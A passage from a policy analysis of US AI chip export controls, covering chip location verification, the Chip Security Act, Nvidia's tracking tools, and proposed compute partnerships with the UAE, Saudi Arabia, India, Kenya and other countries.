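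Avellar suggests using timing checks first, then video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. CSET prefers a similar combination. Its researchers would first let companies try their own methods, and BIS could then require the best ones. They also want a certified third party to run the servers and a single body to track each chip's intended location, even when the chip changes hands. But they think people have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

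### Easier exports for verifiable chips

Burga turned the idea into a draft licensing rule in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, which he wrote as an IFP fellow while the Diffusion Framework was still in place. In countries with a higher risk of diversion, including India, Malaysia and Singapore, the rule would have cut the framework's small-order limit from about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, worth about $42.5 million, to 200. Chips with a new "High Security" certificate would have kept the limit of 1,700. Thirty shell companies could then have imported 6,000 uncertified chips a year instead of 51,000.

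To get a certificate, a chip company would have had to show that its chip could verify its location or would become much less useful if moved to a prohibited country, and that this feature was hard to tamper with. The company would have had to prove this itself because BIS has too few staff to do the testing.

Despite its appeal to exporters, the proposal would not have loosened any existing control. It would have restricted ordinary chips and exempted secure ones. Burga chose this design so that BIS would be no worse off if the security features failed. The drawback is that a chip company would do the work only to keep its existing sales, a weaker incentive than the new market access that Aarne, Fist and Withers had in mind. Burga accepts that other versions could relax controls for friendly countries such as Poland, but he rules out doing so for China and Russia because a determined state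 might defeat any mechanism. Aarne and his co-authors had been willing to consider some Chinese customers.

Burga's draft would amend the framework's small-order exception, which no longer exists because the framework was rescinded in May 2025. A version in the CNAS primer is easier to adapt to the current rules. Under that version, BIS would normally approve licenses for the UAE or Vietnam if the chips had secure location verification, and normally refuse them otherwise. BIS had already taken a step in this direction by requiring national validated end users to verify that their chips had not left the destination country.

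### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require such features. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, controlled AI chips would need "chip security mechanisms", such as periodic location checks, before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill does not prescribe a technology. According to CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, it would also accept regular on-site audits, which matters for data centers that stay off the internet.

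Joseph Hoefer, who works in government relations in Washington, argues against location tracking in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. He expects it to create new vulnerabilities and impose large costs on trusted US companies, while doing little to stop the next DeepSeek. He prefers better vetting of customers, tighter oversight of resellers and closer monitoring of cloud services. Grunewald and Fist want better vetting too, so the dispute is mostly about whether tracking adds enough to justify its cost. It probably does for large data centers because, as Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* points out, a smuggler supplying one has to fake the location of many thousands of chips. Hoefer has the better case when only a few dozen chips are involved.

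On privacy, Burga replies that a timing check locates a chip only to within an area tens to hundreds of miles across and does not reveal what the chip is computing. Foreign distrust is harder to answer because it depends on what buyers believe. CSIS asks whether the features would damage global trust in US technology, and Nvidia has campaigned on the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

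CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids such things, but the text it quotes only says that the act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A company could still add one voluntarily. The clause also weakens enforcement, because without a kill switch a smuggled chip keeps working after BIS has found out about it.

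In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since told MIT Technology Review that in private technical discussions, Nvidia's staff reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays the interview.

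Nvidia's own products support Foster's account. In December 2025, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring this kind of monitoring for some customers. It reportedly first told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to join a monitoring program to get official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Chief executive Jensen Huang was due to appear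 before Congress the next day, according to ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026).

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia's tool is free. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, though that is only about half the number in xAI's cluster for Grok 4. This shows that tracking is feasible, but it is weaker evidence that tracking works against smugglers, since customers who adopted the tool voluntarily had little reason to cheat.

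Grunewald and Fist modeled two smuggling routes: a cloud company that serves as a front, and a shell company that buys a few servers from a reseller. The new requirement targets only the first. The Chip Security Act would cover both, because its requirements would apply to every controlled chip that leaves the country.

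## Partnerships, cloud services and model access

Even when a chip's location can be verified, US officials must still decide how many chips each partner may have. The Diffusion Framework set those limits with one formula for about 150 countries. In *Global Compute and National Security*, published two months after BIS rescinded the framework, Egan wants Washington to negotiate individually with the most important partners. The United States and its closest allies would keep the largest training clusters, and American companies would supply subfrontier compute elsewhere. BIS would also enforce the controls on China more strictly.

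### Why Egan thinks caps are not enough

Egan expects countries to accept worse technology if better technology is too expensive or too hard to get. Her main evidence is the Digital Silk Road, a Chinese program that has built data centers, cables and mobile networks abroad since 2015. Huawei still makes about 30 percent of the world's telecommunications equipment despite a long US campaign against it, and removing that equipment is slow and costly. In late 2024 Congress authorized another $3 billion to help rural American phone companies remove their Huawei equipment.

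Some countries may try to avoid both suppliers. The Dutch parliament has approved motions for a national cloud, and the European Commission hopes to raise the equivalent of $230 billion for large AI computing centers. The Netherlands and Germany also make equipment that advanced chip factories need, so US controls on China work only if they cooperate. Egan fears that Washington will lose this cooperation if it keeps imposing rules without consulting them.

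The comparison with Huawei's phone networks is weaker than it looks for now, because China can't make enough AI chips even for itself. Egan accepts this and sees little immediate risk that the Gulf states will switch to Chinese suppliers. Her case depends on her expectation that, by the time China can export in bulk, a partner that has built its data centers around American chips will find it too expensive to change.

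CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a later report that she wrote with James Sanders and Rory Madigan, makes this harder to believe. It rejects the idea that selling chips to China would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware, partly because chips alone do not create lasting lock-in. Brazil and Saudi Arabia have no chip industry like China's, so they may be easier to keep as customers, but they could still buy Chinese chips for their next data center.

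### Six partners

Egan chooses partners for three reasons. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are nondemocratic states with enough money and energy to compete with the United States in compute. India and Brazil are emerging economies with strong AI ambitions that could move closer to China. Australia and the United Kingdom, which belong to the AUKUS defense partnership with the United States, are the only countries she would trust to share frontier compute.

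| Partner | What it would get | What the United States would seek |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Large data centers, faster chip shipments, joint projects in other countries | Security standards, customer checks, no diversion |
| Saudi Arabia | Secure data centers, exchanges for training workers, AI applications | Limits on Chinese access, still to be negotiated |
| India | A joint AI agreement, with work on public services and medicines | A large market and a counterweight to China |
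| Brazil | Chips, plus cooperation in areas such as farming | No remote Chinese use of frontier compute |
| Australia | A joint frontier data center at a remote, guarded site | Land, energy and physical safety |
| United Kingdom | A part in joint frontier projects | AI talent, security expertise and lessons from faster planning rules |

The two least democratic partners would get some of the largest data centers. Egan attributes this mostly to electricity. New data centers in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection, while the UAE's rulers can override permitting rules. If American companies are going to build in the Gulf anyway, she would rather Washington attach conditions while it still has leverage.

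But no Gulf state can overtake the United States in compute without American chips, so Washington could also keep the region behind by selling it fewer. The stronger reason to sell is what the Gulf offers in return, including investment in American data centers and money for projects in poorer countries.

### Is the Abu Dhabi campus subfrontier?

The plan got its first large test before Egan published it. In May 2025 the U.S. and UAE governments unveiled a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Under a related deal, the UAE could reportedly import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year through 2027, and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get 20 percent, and American companies building in the UAE would get the rest. For every facility in the UAE, G42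 would have to build an equivalent one in the United States.

These terms are far looser than the Diffusion Framework's. G42's 100,000 chips a year are twice what the national cap allowed a country over three years. To place the other 400,000 in one country under the 7 percent rule, American companies would have had to add about 5.7 million chips worldwide, whereas G42's matching requirement is only one for one.

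Egan supports the partnership but asks for safeguards, using the framework's security requirements as a starting point. The data centers would need strong physical and cyber security to protect AI companies' intellectual property, such as model weights. Operators would have to check their cloud customers, and technical and other measures would have to keep chips from reaching China.

She is cautious because G42 agreed to give up its Chinese holdings as part of its deal with Microsoft, but reportedly transferred them to another fund controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser.

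Judged by size alone, the finished campus would be frontier-scale. Egan cites an IFP estimate that training one leading model will probably take five gigawatts as soon as 2030, and a RAND estimate of up to eight. The campus could therefore power a whole frontier training run by IFP's estimate and well over half of one by RAND's. The reported chip imports for a single year are two and a half times the number of chips in xAI's cluster for Grok 4.

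The case for calling it subfrontier depends on who owns the chips. If G42 controls a fifth of the campus, it has about one gigawatt, or a fifth of what IFP expects a leading training run to need. Using power as a proxy for compute, that would put G42 roughly one year behind, since frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. The case also requires American companies to keep control of the other four-fifths in a country whose rulers control the land and the power supply.

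Egan's more practical requirement is that the Gulf states must not overtake the United States in compute. The campus could meet it and still host frontier training runs, which she wants to reserve for the United States and its closest allies. Similar problems would arise elsewhere. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, wants a 6.6-gigawatt facility by 2034, and a Brazilian developer plans a 4.75-gigawatt cluster.

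### What the Gulf has built

Construction is far behind these totals. As of September 2026, the first 200 megawatts, 4 percent of the planned campus, were due to come online by the end of the year, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. They are part of Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt first phase, which OpenAI and other American companies are helping to build at a cost of $30 billion.

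The war with Iran has changed the design of Stargate UAE. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces threatened the Stargate campus. Emirati officials now expect to spread the later phases over several sites, perhaps with some underground, although G42 says work is going as planned. Separate sites will be harder to use for one enormous training run unless fast connections link them. The campus may therefore end up closer to subfrontier for reasons unrelated to export policy.

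Electricity supply could also slow construction. At full size, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

Aleria, another Emirati company, is deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, Humain is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and says its plans for more than six gigawatts of data centers are on schedule despite the war, according to the business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (الاقتصادية) in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

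US rules have changed faster than construction has progressed. Since July 10, 2026, the Emirati government, including its armed forces, has been able to buy advanced AI chips without a license. G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, can do the same. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out the rule, which still requires other buyers in the UAE to get a license or approval. In return, the UAE reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

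The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they will have to apply again. The rule does not specify how a company would qualify as American. Moving their headquarters to the US would do little to address Egan's worry if the same people still controlled the business.

The United States has given the UAE unusual trust. Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items* (2026) notes that the UAE is the only country in its new export group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes. Saudi Arabia is not in the group.

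The rule leaves existing bans on certain users and uses in place, but it sets no security standards for data centers and requires no checks on cloud customers. It also omits the figure of 500,000 chips and G42's 20 percent share. The underlying agreement may still include such terms.

Critics fear that G42 could rent its computing power to China (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The rule does little to help outsiders decide who is right, and location checks can't detect this kind of rental.

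### Sharing AI without large clusters

Most countries can use AI without a campus like Abu Dhabi's. A hospital or ministry can rent chips through a cloud service, or send questions to a model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. In both cases the provider can limit how much a customer uses and close an account.

Egan wants the US government to subsidize this kind of access. It would work with American AI companies to give computing credits to universities, governments and nonprofits in partner countries, especially in the Indo-Pacific and poorer regions.

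Egan also wants public money for practical applications in medicine, farming and industry. AI companies have little reason to build these, because a tool tailored to one model can become obsolete when the next model comes out. She hopes that useful applications will make countries less eager to pay for their own clusters.

That may work for a government that mainly wants better services. It is less likely to satisfy Brazil, whose president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has said the country should not wait for AI to come from China, the United States, South Korea or Japan.

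Egan proposed financing data centers and other large projects through two federal lenders. The Development Finance Corporation (DFC) invests in developing countries, and the Export-Import Bank helps foreign customers buy American goods. When she wrote, the DFC had already used close to $50 billion of its $60 billion limit, on projects ranging from solar power to cashews, and could not operate in high-income countries. She asked Congress for more money for the DFC, more freedom in choosing countries, and priority for AI projects that use American models or companies. The Export-Import Bank had $135 billion in financing authority.

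*Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues for a similar program. GovAI would add training for foreign users and trade agreements that encourage reliance on American AI and cloud companies, with strong security standards attached. It sees export promotion as a complement to controls on China, since Chinese companies will find it harder to enter any market that adopts American systems.

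Foreign governments may still worry that an American provider, or the US government, could read their data. Egan's main answer is confidential computing, which uses a protected area of the chip to keep data encrypted so that no one else, including the cloud company, can read it even while a program is using it. Egan also wants more research on federated learning, which lets several organizations train a model together without pooling their raw data, and on homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted throughout.

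Privacy makes some of her other safeguards harder to apply. A cloud company that can't see a customer's data will find it harder to tell whether the customer is training a dangerous model. It can still check who the customer is and count the chips in use, which is probably enough to spot a very large training run, but not a small harmful project.

### Kenya and the problem of dependence

Egan's example for poorer countries is a $1 billion geothermal-powered data center that G42 and Microsoft planned in Kenya. American companies are often reluctant to make large, long-term investments in such markets without outside support. The UAE could supply money, construction experience and business contacts in Africa, and in exchange would get its own chips faster. American partners would own enough of each project to enforce security rules and keep the compute for local users rather than China.

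Egan called this "a successful template" in July 2025, when the data center was still a plan. The announcement shows that Emirati money can interest an American company in Kenya, but not that Kenyan researchers and businesses could afford the service or would have any say over who else used it.

G42 has taken a similar approach in India, where it agreed to deploy a supercomputer with chips from the American company Cerebras. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) presents the deal as competition for American companies. A partnership can therefore spread American chips and still take business from American cloud providers.

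A country that relies on a data center run by foreign companies can lose access in a dispute. Egan makes this point about China, which blocked Australian lobsters after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. But she also praises the influence the United States gained from the global financial system, and mentions the removal of Iranian banks from the SWIFT payment network in 2012. Kenyan officials could read both examples as reasons to avoid depending on either China or the United States.

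The June 2026 order to Anthropic illustrates the danger. It covered Australians and Britons as well as citizens of rival countries, and it led the company to withdraw its two most capable models for everyone. A hospital abroad that had built a service around either model would have lost that model. A partner would struggle to plan around both this order and BIS's decision the next month to let the Emirati government buy advanced chips without a license.

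Owning chips gives some protection against being cut off. The chips keep working after a supplier stops selling, unless they contain a shutdown mechanism, and their owner can run models whose weights are already public. The owner will still need spare parts and newer chips, and public models may be worse than the ones an American company has withdrawn. Credits and rented access cost a poor country much less but give it the least protection if the supplier withdraws them.

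*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, draws on Washington's changes of direction to argue that countries aligned with the United States should be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control for their security, and should spread their digital infrastructure among like-minded states. It also argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because developers can improve models through better algorithms and design.

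Its alternative is to control several things at once, including training compute, cloud access to powerful systems, and the queries people may run on them. This would be harder for an adversary to evade than chip controls alone. It would also give Washington more ways to cut off a friendly country, unless allies shared the decisions, as Chatham House recommends.

Egan would reply that partners have few better options for now, since building a separate supply chain would be very expensive. Confidential computing may ease fears about spying, but it can't prevent a cutoff. To guard against one, governments would need something like a promise of continued service or a long notice period. GovAI's trade agreements would be a natural place for either, although a future administration could still break them.

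### When chips are scarce at home

A partnership also has to compete with American buyers for chips. In May 2026 CNAS reported that chip production had become the tightest limit on new AI computing capacity. TSMC's chief executive had said that demand for its advanced chips was about three times what it could make, and did not expect supply to catch up until 2027. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier.

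Shortages also make computing credits more expensive. For 2026, Congress had approved only $30 million to continue a program that gives American researchers access to compute, and CNAS wants it to provide much more. The US government may find it hard to justify free compute for foreign scientists when it provides so little funding for its own.

The report still recommends selling aggressively to allies. It argues that most chip exports go to data centers that American companies build abroad, and that those companies can use the compute to serve customers or develop new models. The companies already plan to rely on foreign sites, so if the US government blocked those exports, they might run short of powered buildings instead of chips.

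This is a good reply for an American-owned data center in Australia. It works less well for the 100,000 chips a year that G42 was due to receive, because the Emirati company would decide how to use them. The report says that sending chips to authoritarian governments leaves fewer for democracies, which it says should have priority. That is hard to reconcile with Egan's 2025 support for large Gulf data centers, unless Emirati investment adds enough American capacity to make up for the chips sent there.

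Georgia Adamson and Tim Fist of IFP have examined when chip sales to China reduce the American supply. Citing their March 2026 analysis, CNAS says that even the older H200 uses the same limited manufacturing capacity as newer chips. When sales of the H200 to China stalled that month, Nvidia moved production capacity at TSMC to its next generation, which American companies had already ordered. Burga's idea, also from IFP, is more relevant to partner countries. It would let buyers import more chips if the chips could verify their location.

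The Trump administration's AI Exports Program, which promotes American AI systems abroad, draws on the same supply of chips. CNAS supports the program as a way to win markets before China can export at scale, but warns that it depends on having enough chips to sell. Until TSMC and the memory makers expand production, cloud and model access will be easier to offer than new clusters, though serving each additional user still takes chip time.
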